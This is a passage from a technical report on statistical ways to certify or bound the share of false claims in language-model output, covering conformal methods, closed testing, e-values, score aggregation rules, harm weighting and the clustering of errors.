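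The results show that calibrating the false share can work on claims from a language model while deleting less than those alternatives. However, the results depend on labels that may be wrong, because some of the reference answers came from language models and a reference answer can leave out a true claim. The limit also holds only on average over all kinds of question, as with conformal factuality.

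### The test on image descriptions

Learn Then Test gives a different sort of guarantee, which does not require the loss to fall as the threshold rises. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) use it in *IntroConformal* for models that describe images. They split each description into claims, show the model the image again and ask whether each claim is true. Each claim's score is the probability the model gives to "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

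To judge a threshold, they calculate the average false share in n labelled descriptions and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For one threshold fixed in advance, the margin is

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With 400 labelled images and δ = 10%, it is 5.4 percentage points. To meet a 10% limit, the false share observed in the calibration set would have to be at most 4.6%.

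The system chooses among many thresholds, though, and some may look good by luck. With up to 50 claims per description, there can be 20,000 candidate thresholds. Bonferroni's correction divides δ by that number, which widens the margin by 7.0 percentage points to 12.4. Atabuzzaman and colleagues still test each threshold at 10%, but add the 7.0 points to the guaranteed limit. With 90% confidence in the calibration, the average false share is therefore at most 17%.

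A corrected guarantee of 10% would have been impossible with 400 images because the margin alone exceeds 10 points. Choosing the threshold from a list of 100 candidates fixed in advance would have reduced the margin to 9.3 points, but the calibration set could then have contained almost no false claims above the chosen threshold.

The measured false shares were well below 17%. The table shows some results for test sets of 100 to 116 images. The last column is calculated without the empty descriptions, which the method counts as having a false share of zero.

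| Task and model | Average false share | Descriptions left empty | Average false share in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 5.4% | 25% | 7.2% |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 4.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.3% | 78% | 1.4% |
| Birds, cars and dogs, Phi-3.5-Vision | 5.9% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 7.5% | 40% | 12.5% |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 53% | 4.3% |

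An earlier method scored claims with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of everyday scenes, it had an average false share of 10.2% but left 57% of descriptions empty, so the false share in the rest was about 24%. Asking the model itself worked much better there. On birds, cars and dogs, the earlier method left 61% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions empty, which was fewer than asking the model itself did.

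Atabuzzaman and colleagues report how many of the claims their filter deleted were true, but not what share of all claims it kept. For LLaVA-1.5 on everyday scenes, the filter caught 97% of the false claims, but about 59% of the claims it deleted were true. For Qwen3-VL, a newer model that made fewer errors, it caught 79% of the false claims, and 88% of the claims it deleted were true. So limiting the share of false claims does not guarantee that most of the text survives, especially when the scores are weak and false claims are rare.

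Errors in the calibration labels also increased the share of LLaVA-1.5 scene descriptions left empty, from 25% to 54% when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels at random, and to 77% when they flipped 15%. The share of false claims fell, because random errors make high-scoring claims look less reliable than they are, which raises the threshold. Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction could instead make the threshold too low.

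### Several scores for one answer

The hallucination detector from Li and colleagues uses arithmetic very close to the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, but it does not check an answer claim by claim. It collects 20 answers from the model to the same question and calculates four scores from them, such as how similar their wording is and how many different meanings they have. It then converts each score to a p-value using 1,000 questions that the model usually answers correctly.

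The detector sorts the four p-values and compares them with rising thresholds. Because the scores are related, it divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4. This produces one decision about one question and doesn't measure or limit the share of false claims in a long text.

Combining scores made the detector more dependable. At a 10% false alarm rate on trivia questions for Llama-2, the combined detector caught 86% of the questions that led to hallucinations, while single scores caught between 30% and 85%. Li and colleagues adjusted the thresholds empirically to reach the 10% rate instead of using the theoretical formula. Combining scores could also improve the score for a single claim. A procedure such as Benjamini-Hochberg would then need to combine that score with those for other claims.

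### An average says little about one text

An FDR that holds on average over many reports may be of little use to a reader judging one. If nine reports in ten contain no false claims and half the claims in the tenth are false, the FDR is 5%, and the reader of the tenth report gets no warning.

If one of the six certified claims in the ten-claim example is false, the false share is one-sixth, or about 17%. An FDR of 5% therefore allows a 30% chance that one of the six is false, because 30% of one-sixth is 5%.

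Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, make this objection and also object that the limit has to be set before anyone sees the data. An editor who tries 5%, finds that too few claims survive and switches to 10% can no longer rely on the 10% limit.

Another problem is that the guarantee covers the certified claims taken together, so it may not hold if the editor uses only some of them. If the procedure certifies 50 claims and five of them are drug doses, the average false share among the doses could be far above 5%.

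A confidence bound for the specific text being checked resolves all three objections. A publisher could then say, with 95% confidence, that at least a certain number of the selected claims are true.

### Closed testing

Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, showed how to get such a bound from closed testing, an older method for controlling the family-wise error rate. Closed testing tests groups of claims as well as single ones. For every possible group, the null hypothesis is that all the claims in it are false. The method rejects a group's null hypothesis only if 5% tests reject the null hypotheses for that group and for every larger group that contains it.

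The proof considers the group of all false claims in the text. The 5% test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis for this group. If the test does not reject it, the method cannot wrongly reject the hypothesis for any smaller group of false claims, because each is part of the full group. So, with 95% confidence, all the method's rejections are correct at once.

To apply this to a selection of claims, the user finds the largest group within it that the method has not rejected. The selection contains at most as many false claims as there are claims in that group. At least the remaining number of claims must be true, although the method may not show which ones.

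The Simes test is a common choice for the 5% test. It rejects the hypothesis that all s claims in a group are false if, for some i from 1 to s, the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05 / s. Like Benjamini-Hochberg, it is valid for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence.

For the six claims that Benjamini-Hochberg certified, the calculation goes as follows:

- Any group that contains claim 1 or claim 2 fails, because their p-values are low enough for the Simes test to reject the hypothesis however many other claims the group contains.
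- Only one group of four among the six avoids both of them, namely claims 3, 4, 5 and 6. The Simes test rejects the hypothesis for this group and for every larger group containing it. The closest case is claims 3 to 10, where the second-smallest p-value is 0.012 and the threshold is 2 × 0.05 / 8 = 0.0125.
- Claims 4, 5 and 6 could all be false. They belong to the group of claims 4 to 10, which the Simes test does not reject.

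We can therefore be 95% confident that at most three of the six claims are false. The average false share is at most 5%, but the bound for this text is 50%.

The same 95% covers every selection the editor might consider, including one made after seeing the results.

| Claims kept | True claims, at least | False share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 25% |
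| 1 to 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 to 7 | 3 | 57% |
| All ten | 3 | 70% |

Keeping four claims is better supported than keeping three, because claims 3 and 4 cannot both be false. If claims 5 and 6 are drug doses, the method gives no assurance that either is correct. An editor could publish the first four claims and have a person check claims 5 and 6.

The 50% bound is a worst case, and the likely number of false claims is much lower. Lowering the required confidence from 95% to 50% in the same calculation gives a figure of zero false claims among the six. Reporting both figures would give readers a rough central estimate and a cautious upper limit.

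Checking every group is feasible for ten claims, which form 1,023 groups, but 60 claims form more than 10¹⁸. Goeman, Meijer, Krebs and Solari (2019), in *Simultaneous control of all false discovery proportions in large-scale multiple hypothesis testing*, gave an exact shortcut for the Simes test. It uses h, the size of the largest group that the test does not reject (7 in the example). For each whole number u from 1 up, the user counts the selected claims with p-values of at most u × 0.05 / h, then subtracts u − 1. The highest result is the minimum number of true claims. In the example, u = 2 gives a threshold of 0.0143, which four of the six claims meet, so the result is 4 − 1 = 3.

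### Bounds that hold at every threshold

Song and colleagues bound the false share using the fact that conformal p-values are ranks in a shared calibration set. For false claims drawn in the same way as the known false ones, the joint distribution of these ranks depends only on the numbers of calibration claims and new claims, not on the checker. A computer can therefore simulate it with random numbers.

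Each simulation draws a calibration set and a set of new false claims, and records how many of the new claims would pass at each threshold. From many such runs, the method finds a curve that has, for example, a 90% probability of staying above the number of passing false claims at every threshold. Dividing the curve's height at a given threshold by the number of claims that actually pass there gives an upper bound on the share that are false. An editor can try different thresholds before choosing one, because the bound covers all of them at once.

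Two refinements tighten the bound. First, adding five claims to a selection can add at most five false ones, so a tight bound on false claims at a strict threshold also limits their number at a looser one. Second, if many claims have very low p-values, they cannot all be false, so the simulation has to allow for fewer false ones.

Song and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a drug-discovery task, picking out drugs that bind strongly to a target in the body. At a 90% confidence level, the bound stayed above the actual false share at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs on the artificial data and 92 of 100 on the drug data. They also simulated an analyst who starts with Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% and raises the limit by five percentage points at a time until at least 5% of the candidates pass. The final limit tended to understate the actual false share, while their bound stayed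 above it.

Because the bound covers every threshold, it is looser at the one the editor chooses. The method also assumes that false claims in the text and in the calibration set are exchangeable, which may not hold if one misread source produces several errors in the same text.

### Choosing the limit afterwards with e-values

Another way to choose the limit after seeing the results is to use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data. Its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis, that the claim is false, holds, so a large e-value is evidence that the claim is true. An e-value can be read as the payout from a one-dollar bet that the claim is true, on terms that do not favor the bettor if the claim is false. By Markov's inequality, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of getting an e-value of 20 or more.

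The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg sorts the n claims from the largest e-value to the smallest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least n / (0.05 × k), and certifies the first k claims. With ten claims, it can certify six only if the sixth-largest e-value is at least 33.3. This procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the claims, without the extra factor in Benjamini-Yekutieli.

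Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, turn the rule around. For each possible number of claims k, they calculate the limit that the selection would just meet:

estimated false share = n / (k × the k-th largest e-value).

Suppose that, in a text with ten claims, the fourth-largest e-value is 40 and the sixth-largest is 12. If the editor keeps the top four claims, the estimated share of false claims among them is 6.25%. If the editor keeps the top six, it is 13.9%. The editor can look at both estimates before choosing. The ratio of the actual share to the estimated share is still at most 1 on average, even though the choice depended on the data.

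Every selected claim has an e-value of at least n / (k × estimate). Each false claim among them adds 1 / (k × estimate) to the ratio, and this amount is at most the claim's e-value divided by n. There are at most n false claims, and each one's e-value averages at most 1, so the ratio averages at most 1.

This removes the need to fix the limit in advance, but the estimate is still an average and does not bound the false share in a particular text. Zhu and Simeone show that the estimate becomes reliable for a single batch as the numbers of calibration examples and candidates grow. A text with 20 or 60 claims may have too few for the estimate to be reliable.

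E-values also tend to require stronger evidence. One standard conversion turns a p-value p into the e-value 1 / (2√p). The smallest of the ten p-values, 0.001, becomes 15.8, but certifying a single claim out of ten at the 5% level requires an e-value of at least 200. None of the ten claims would pass.

Zhu and Simeone calculate e-values directly from scores, dividing a new score by the average of the calibration scores and the new score taken together. In fact-checking, the calibration set would be known false claims. If scores go from 0 to 1 and false claims average 0.2, no claim can have an e-value much above 5, so the estimated false share can never be below about 20%. To get lower estimates, the checker's scores would need rescaling so that claims with strong evidence stand out far more.

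Only the methods of Prinster and colleagues and of Atabuzzaman and colleagues have been tested directly on claims from a language model, and both limit an average. Zhu and Simeone's real data concerned student job placements, the shapes of molecules and readings from shuttle sensors. Song and colleagues didn't test their method on language-model claims either, and both of Goeman's papers on closed testing appeared before claim-by-claim checking of AI-written texts became common.

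Researchers could test the bounds for single texts without much new data, because the medical answers that Prinster and colleagues used already have a label and a score for every claim. They could use the false claims in some of the answers for calibration, calculate a 95% bound for each of the others, and count how many of those contain more false claims than their bound allows.

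## Letting the weakest or the gravest claim decide

A publisher can give some claims more influence over the verdict than others. It can let the weakest claim decide, which is the one with the lowest score, or the gravest, which is the one that would do the most harm if false. These are often different claims, since a checker can be nearly certain of a drug dose but doubtful about a founding date.

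### Combining the scores

Suppose two texts have five claims each. The claims in text A score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, and every claim in text B scores 0.76.

| Rule | Formula for scores s₁ to sₙ | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | 0.53 | 0.76 |
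| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for both texts. Every other rule scores text A lower because of its one weak claim. Some systems add a hard override, which sets the result to zero if the evidence contradicts any claim. If the last claim in text A scored zero because a source contradicted it, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.72, but the override would fail the text.

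If the scores are correct probabilities, three of these results have a plain meaning. The arithmetic mean is the expected share of true claims, which is 3.8 out of 5 for both texts. The product is the chance that all the claims are true, if they are independent. The minimum is an upper limit on that chance whether or not the claims are independent, because a text can't be more likely to be wholly true than its most doubtful claim is to be true. Text A therefore has at most a 20% chance of being wholly true, and text B at most 76%.

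The geometric mean converts the product into a per-claim average, which can make a long text look safer than it is. If 60 independent claims have a geometric mean probability of 0.98, the chance that they are all true is only 30%.

Another option is to drop the low-scoring claims and average the rest. Text A then scores 0.90 and overtakes text B, which makes sense only if an editor really deletes the weak claim. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

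### What happens as the text gets longer

The minimum tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the quality of its claims stays the same. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of scoring 0.2 and otherwise scores 0.9. The table shows the average result for texts of three lengths.

| Rule | 5 claims | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
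| Geometric mean | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

A publisher who rejects every text whose lowest claim score is below 0.5 would reject 23% of the 5-claim texts, 64% of the 20-claim texts and 95% of the 60-claim texts. This rule is reasonable if the reader needs every claim to be true, because longer texts are more likely to contain a false one, but it would mislead a publisher who wants to know which writer or model is more careful.

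One way to correct for length is to use the Šidák correction again, this time to find how unusual the lowest score would be in a wholly true text with the same number of claims. If 1% of true claims score as low as the weakest claim in the text, and scores are independent, the chance that at least one of n true claims scores that low is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 5 claims and 45% for 60. The same low score is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem in a short text and very weak evidence in a long one.

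### Averages did better at predicting the share of correct claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared four rules for combining an answer's claim scores into one number. They tested the rules on answers from five models to 900 prompts, of which 500 asked for biographies and 400 asked about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each rule, they measured the correlation between the combined score and the share of claims that a language model judged correct against Wikipedia.

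The arithmetic mean did best overall. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average came close, and the two beat it in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Even with the arithmetic mean, the best scoring method for each model reached correlations of only 0.60 to 0.74 on the biographies and 0.37 to 0.62 on the other prompts.

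This test favors the arithmetic mean, because the quantity to predict was itself an arithmetic mean. A publisher who uses the minimum usually wants to know whether a text contains any false claim. These answers would have been a poor test of that, because nearly all of them probably contained an error. They had about 25 claims each, of which 65% to 79% were correct, depending on the model and dataset. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more than estimating the share of correct claims.

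### A geometric mean with an override

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe HallDetect, a system that runs on a consumer graphics card. A language model splits a text into claims, and a smaller model compares each claim with the source document. It reads the source whole and also cut into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 passages. The score for a claim is

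strongest support in any passage − strongest contradiction in any passage,

so it runs from −1 to 1. HallDetect takes the geometric mean of the claim scores but replaces it with zero if any claim scores zero or less. It flags the text if the result is below 0.5.

In a long text, one bad claim has little effect on the result unless it triggers the override, which sets the result to zero when any claim's score is negative. If 59 claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.83 and the text passes easily. If that claim scores −0.01 instead, the text fails. The override is meant for claims that the source clearly contradicts, but a claim that the source barely mentions can also trigger it. For example, a claim with support of 0.02 and contradiction of 0.03 scores −0.01.

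The researchers tested HallDetect on four sets of texts, with three different models extracting the claims.

| Texts | Flawed texts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 96–100% | 58–64% |
| Summaries with planted errors | 86–95% | 53–62% |
| Answers to biomedical questions | 89–98% | 31–51% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 82–95% | 21–22% |

When the small model compared each news summary with its source in a single step, it caught only 52% of the flawed summaries, though 83% of its flags were correct. HallDetect missed far fewer but raised many more false alarms. On dialogues, nearly four in five of its flags were wrong, which is too many for a system that rejects texts automatically. Oukelmoun and colleagues prefer this trade-off for audits, where they consider a missed error worse than a false alarm.

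The comparison does not show how much the override contributed, because splitting the text into claims and the source into passages may also have helped. A cleaner test would apply several rules to the same claim scores.

### The lowest score is often noise

Two studies compared averages with extremes using information about single words instead of claims. Their results are relevant because the longer a text is, the more likely its minimum is to be a meaningless low value, whether the units are words or claims.

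*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer using the probabilities a language model gives to its own tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The method averages the probabilities within each word, then across each pair of neighboring words, and uses the lowest pair average as the answer's score. The paper compares this score with perplexity, which averages over the whole answer, and with the lowest probability of any single token. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

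| Human-labelled texts | Perplexity | Least confident token | Least confident word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (899 answers) | 47.3 | 42.8 | 58.7 |
| FELM (847 answers) | 57.3 | 49.0 | 59.6 |

On short answers to factual questions, scoring by the least confident token beat scoring by perplexity by about 13 points on average. On these longer texts, it did worse than perplexity and no better than guessing. A rare but correct name can have a very low probability, and a longer text is more likely to contain one.

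Averaging the values of two neighboring words reduces that noise, but with a geometric or harmonic mean, the result on RAGTruth fell below 39 because one low value could still pull the pair's average down. On short answers, the choice of mean changed the result by at most 0.34 points. Even the best version was only modestly better than guessing on the long texts. On FELM, two methods that used the model's full range of next-token probabilities did better, at 63.2 and 64.9.

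For claims, this suggests confirming a very low score before letting it decide the verdict. A second checker or a person could recheck only the few weakest claims, which takes much less work than rechecking the whole text.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained a detector instead of choosing a formula by hand. It turns a model's internal state at each token into 256 learned features, keeps each feature's highest value across the answer (max pooling), and combines those values into one score. Another version averages each feature over all the tokens instead (mean pooling).

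Max pooling had a higher AUROC than averaging in all 12 tests on short answers, with an average gain of 1.5 to 2.1 points per dataset. It also scored higher in all six tests on longer answers, by 1 to 12 points. Fujikawa and Sato's mathematical explanation is that if only a few tokens carry signs of an error, averaging weakens the signal the detector learns from, roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

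The learning step was essential because it taught the detector which extreme values indicate errors. The maximum of the model's raw internal values, taken before any features were extracted, did worse than the mean in 9 of the 12 short-answer tests.

The results on long answers need some caution because GPT-5 mini labelled the answers from its own knowledge, without sources. At the longer limit of 1,024 tokens, the training data for two of the three models also contained only 69 and 35 answers with errors. The detector judges each answer as a whole and doesn't list the false claims, so it could supplement claim-by-claim checking but not replace it.

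### Good rankings and wrong probabilities

A score can rank claims usefully and still be wrong as a probability. Bouchard and colleagues tested PageRank, which measures how central a claim is in a network of claims and answers. It ranked claims better than any other method in some of their tests, but its calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of claims that were correct, was above 0.6 throughout. Most of the other methods rarely got this error below 0.1.

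How much inaccurate scores matter depends on the rule used to combine them. Suppose 60 independent claims each have a 98% chance of being true, but the checker scores them all at 0.95. The arithmetic mean is only 0.03 too low. The product gives a 4.6% chance that the text is free of errors, when the real chance is 30%.

Judging a text by its lowest claim score requires only that the scores put claims in the right order. Squaring every score, for example, would not change which claim scores lowest or which of two texts has the higher minimum, though the publisher would have to square the cut-off too. Conformal factuality can likewise work with badly calibrated scores, because it sets its threshold by rank. A publisher who wants to state a probability or weigh the expected harm of an error needs calibrated scores.

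### Major errors in OpenAI's figures

A low score shows that a claim is doubtful, but not how serious the error would be if the claim were false. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, separates major errors from minor ones. A grading model with web access checked answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. The card reports the share of claims with an error of either kind and the share of responses with at least one major error.

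The table combines OpenAI's published figures with a calculation of how many responses would contain an error of any size if errors were independent.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error (calculated) | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
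| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made about 7.5 claims per response, including incorrect ones. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error (1 − 0.955^7.5). The share of responses with a major error was only a sixth of that, so either most of the errors were minor, or they clustered in a few responses, or both.

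Clustering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At these rates, 100 responses contain about 34 incorrect claims. If all 34 were major and fell in 4.8 responses, each of those responses would contain about seven, or nearly every claim in it. If errors are instead independent, about one in seven was major, compared with more than one in five for o3 and GPT-4o.

The line between major and minor errors therefore greatly affects the headline figure. OpenAI found 75% agreement between its grading model and people on whether claims were correct, but it did not measure agreement on whether errors were major.

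### How the measure changed in 2026

Comparing figures across OpenAI's reports is risky even when the measures have the same names. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. The same comparison listed GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% and 7.3%. For GPT-5 Thinking, that claim-level rate is three-quarters lower than in the original GPT-5 card, while the response-level rate is half again as high. A change in the prompts, the grading or the length of the answers could explain this, so the figures are best compared only within one report.

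In 2026, OpenAI began to report results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and to count responses with any error instead of only those with a major one. When it announced GPT-5.4, OpenAI said the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error.

The gap was wider for the next model. According to OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The card attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If the 23% means 23% fewer false claims, and errors are independent, responses would need roughly a quarter more claims to produce this result. A GPT-5.5 answer therefore gives the reader more correct information but is almost as likely to contain an error as a GPT-5.4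 answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports how often the model makes any error, and adds how often it repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The second measure brings importance back in a different way, because the mistake mattered enough for someone to report it. It is also biased toward mistakes that users can recognize, and a patient may never notice a wrong dose. OpenAI warns that the flagged conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

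### Weighting claims by harm

A publisher can go beyond two classes of error by giving each claim a weight w for the harm it would do if it were false. If q is the probability that the claim is false, then

expected loss = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ.

This sum is valid no matter how the errors depend on one another, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The table applies it to a made-up medical text of 60 claims.

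| Kind of claim | Number | Weight | Chance that each is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Other clinical details | 9 | 5 | 2% | 0.9 |
| Background facts | 50 | 1 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Total | 60 | | | 4.4 |

A reviewer with time to check only one claim should check the dose, because that removes an expected loss of 1.0, compared with 0.05 for a background fact. A system that picks the claim with the lowest score would send the reviewer to a background fact, because the checker doubts the dose least.

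The total still grows with length. With 500 background facts instead of 50, the expected loss rises to 26.9, and the text could fail because of its trivia. Dividing by the total weight prevents this but lets a writer offset a grave error by adding background facts. If the dose is the only false claim, the weighted share of correct claims is 49% in the 60-claim text and 84% in the longer one.

Setting a separate limit for each kind of claim avoids both problems. A publisher could accept a text only if every drug dose passes a strict test, but allow up to 5% of the background facts to be false. The all-or-nothing test would then apply only to the few claims that could cause serious harm, so it would reject far fewer sound texts than if it applied to all 60 claims.

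The main objection is that someone has to choose and defend the weights, and a publisher who sets them after seeing the errors can excuse almost any text. A weight of 100 for the dose has no scientific basis, and a manufacturer and a patient might choose very different numbers. The weight also depends on the reader, since a wrong founding date is trivial in a medical leaflet but may matter a lot in a legal dispute about a company.

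Equal weights are a choice too, and many decisions don't depend on the exact weight. If each background fact has a weight of 1, a text with one wrong dose has a higher loss than a text with three wrong background facts for any dose weight above 3. People who disagree about whether that weight should be 20 or 200 would therefore still rank the two texts the same way, though they may disagree about whether either is good enough to publish. A publisher can check whether such a disagreement affects the verdict by recalculating it with the lowest and highest weights its experts consider reasonable, and can send the text to a person if the verdict changes.

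Evaluators can also choose test questions on which mistakes are likely to matter. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, where it hallucinated 26.8% less when using the web and 19.7% less without it. The GPT-5 card includes health tests in which at least two physicians validated each example. Some of these tests check whether the model warns users about a possible emergency. Choosing questions this way avoids weighting every claim, but a subject is only a rough guide to harm, since an answer about medicine can also contain trivial errors.

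## Do errors in one text come independently?

Many of the worked figures so far assume that errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't make other claims in the text more likely to be false. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) points out that standard evaluation measures make the same assumption.

The main views on how to reach a verdict differ on whether errors occur independently. If they do, nearly every long text contains an error, so a rule that allows no false claims rejects almost everything, and a publisher has to tolerate some false claims. If errors cluster, many long texts are wholly true and a few contain many errors. Trying to find the wholly true ones is then worthwhile, and the average share of false claims is a poor guide to any single text. Some statistical procedures also lose their guarantees when errors are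 related.

### What a small correlation does to a long text

The within-text correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every text is either wholly true or wholly false. In the 60-claim example, where 5% of claims are false, 4.6% of texts have no errors if errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 39%.

The 39% comes from the beta-binomial model, in which each text has its own error rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. Every true claim is then a sign that the text is one of the better ones. The first claim has a 5% chance of being false. If the first k claims are all true, the next has a chance of 0.45 / (9 + k), which is down to 0.7% by the 60th claim. The chance that all 60 are true is

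(1 − 0.45/9) × (1 − 0.45/10) × … × (1 − 0.45/68) ≈ 0.39.

For an average error rate q and a correlation c, the 9 becomes 1/c − 1 and the 0.45 becomes q × (1/c − 1). The table shows the share of texts with no false claims when q is 5%.

| Within-text correlation | 10 claims | 60 claims | 600 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4.6% | almost zero |
| 0.01 | 61% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 25% | 3% |
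| 0.1 | 70% | 39% | 14% |

The average share of false claims is 5% in every case. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same text, fewer texts contain errors than if errors were independent, but flawed 60-claim texts average 4.9 false claims instead of 3.1. The share of texts with more than a tenth of their claims false rises from 3% to 15%.

The average error rate and the correlation between errors do not determine what share of texts are error-free. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves this for repeated attempts at a task, and the same mathematics applies to claims. Suppose 66% of texts are certain to be error-free and each claim in the rest has a 14.5% chance of being false. The average is still 5% and the correlation still 0.1, but 66% of texts are error-free. Now suppose instead that one text in 191 is wholly false and each claim in the others has an independent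 4.5% chance of being false. The average and correlation are the same, but only 6% of texts are error-free.

### Does one error lead to another?

Errors can cluster because one false claim leads the model to make more, or because some texts are harder to get right. Most of the research is about the first cause.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered immediately, often wrongly, and then gave false reasons for their wrong answers. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it said that 13 is not a factor. In such separate checks, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false reasons as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The questions were designed to provoke the effect, so these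 figures do not show how common it is in ordinary reports.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, looked at more typical texts. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, and changed only the requested length. Between 100 and about 500 words, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions. They then tested three possible causes on the biographies:

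- **Error propagation.** The correlation between the errors of neighboring claims was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. The researchers also planted an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth. Support in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all later sentences it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.
- **Long context.** A section on the person's career was about 92.5% supported whether 100 or 400 words came before it.
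- **Running out of well-known facts.** When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on one part of a life, fewer claims were supported than when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, the figures were 86.0% and 88.3%.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the third cause explains most of the decline. The planted-error test was rather mild, though, because little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A wrong profession might have affected more of the text.

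*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) reached a very different conclusion: fabrications lead to further fabrications, and the effect is stronger in larger models. The study used four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one.

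An obscure topic could produce a run of errors even if no error caused another. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison on mixed responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim. Every column of the table except the last shows results for these mixed responses.

| Model size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Relative risk in all responses |
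|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

Chakrabarti also used a larger model to steer the models, as they wrote, away from words on which the larger and smaller model disagreed unusually strongly. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. Steering only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. These results fit the idea that one error leads to another, but the larger model may also have supplied knowledge that the smaller one lacked.

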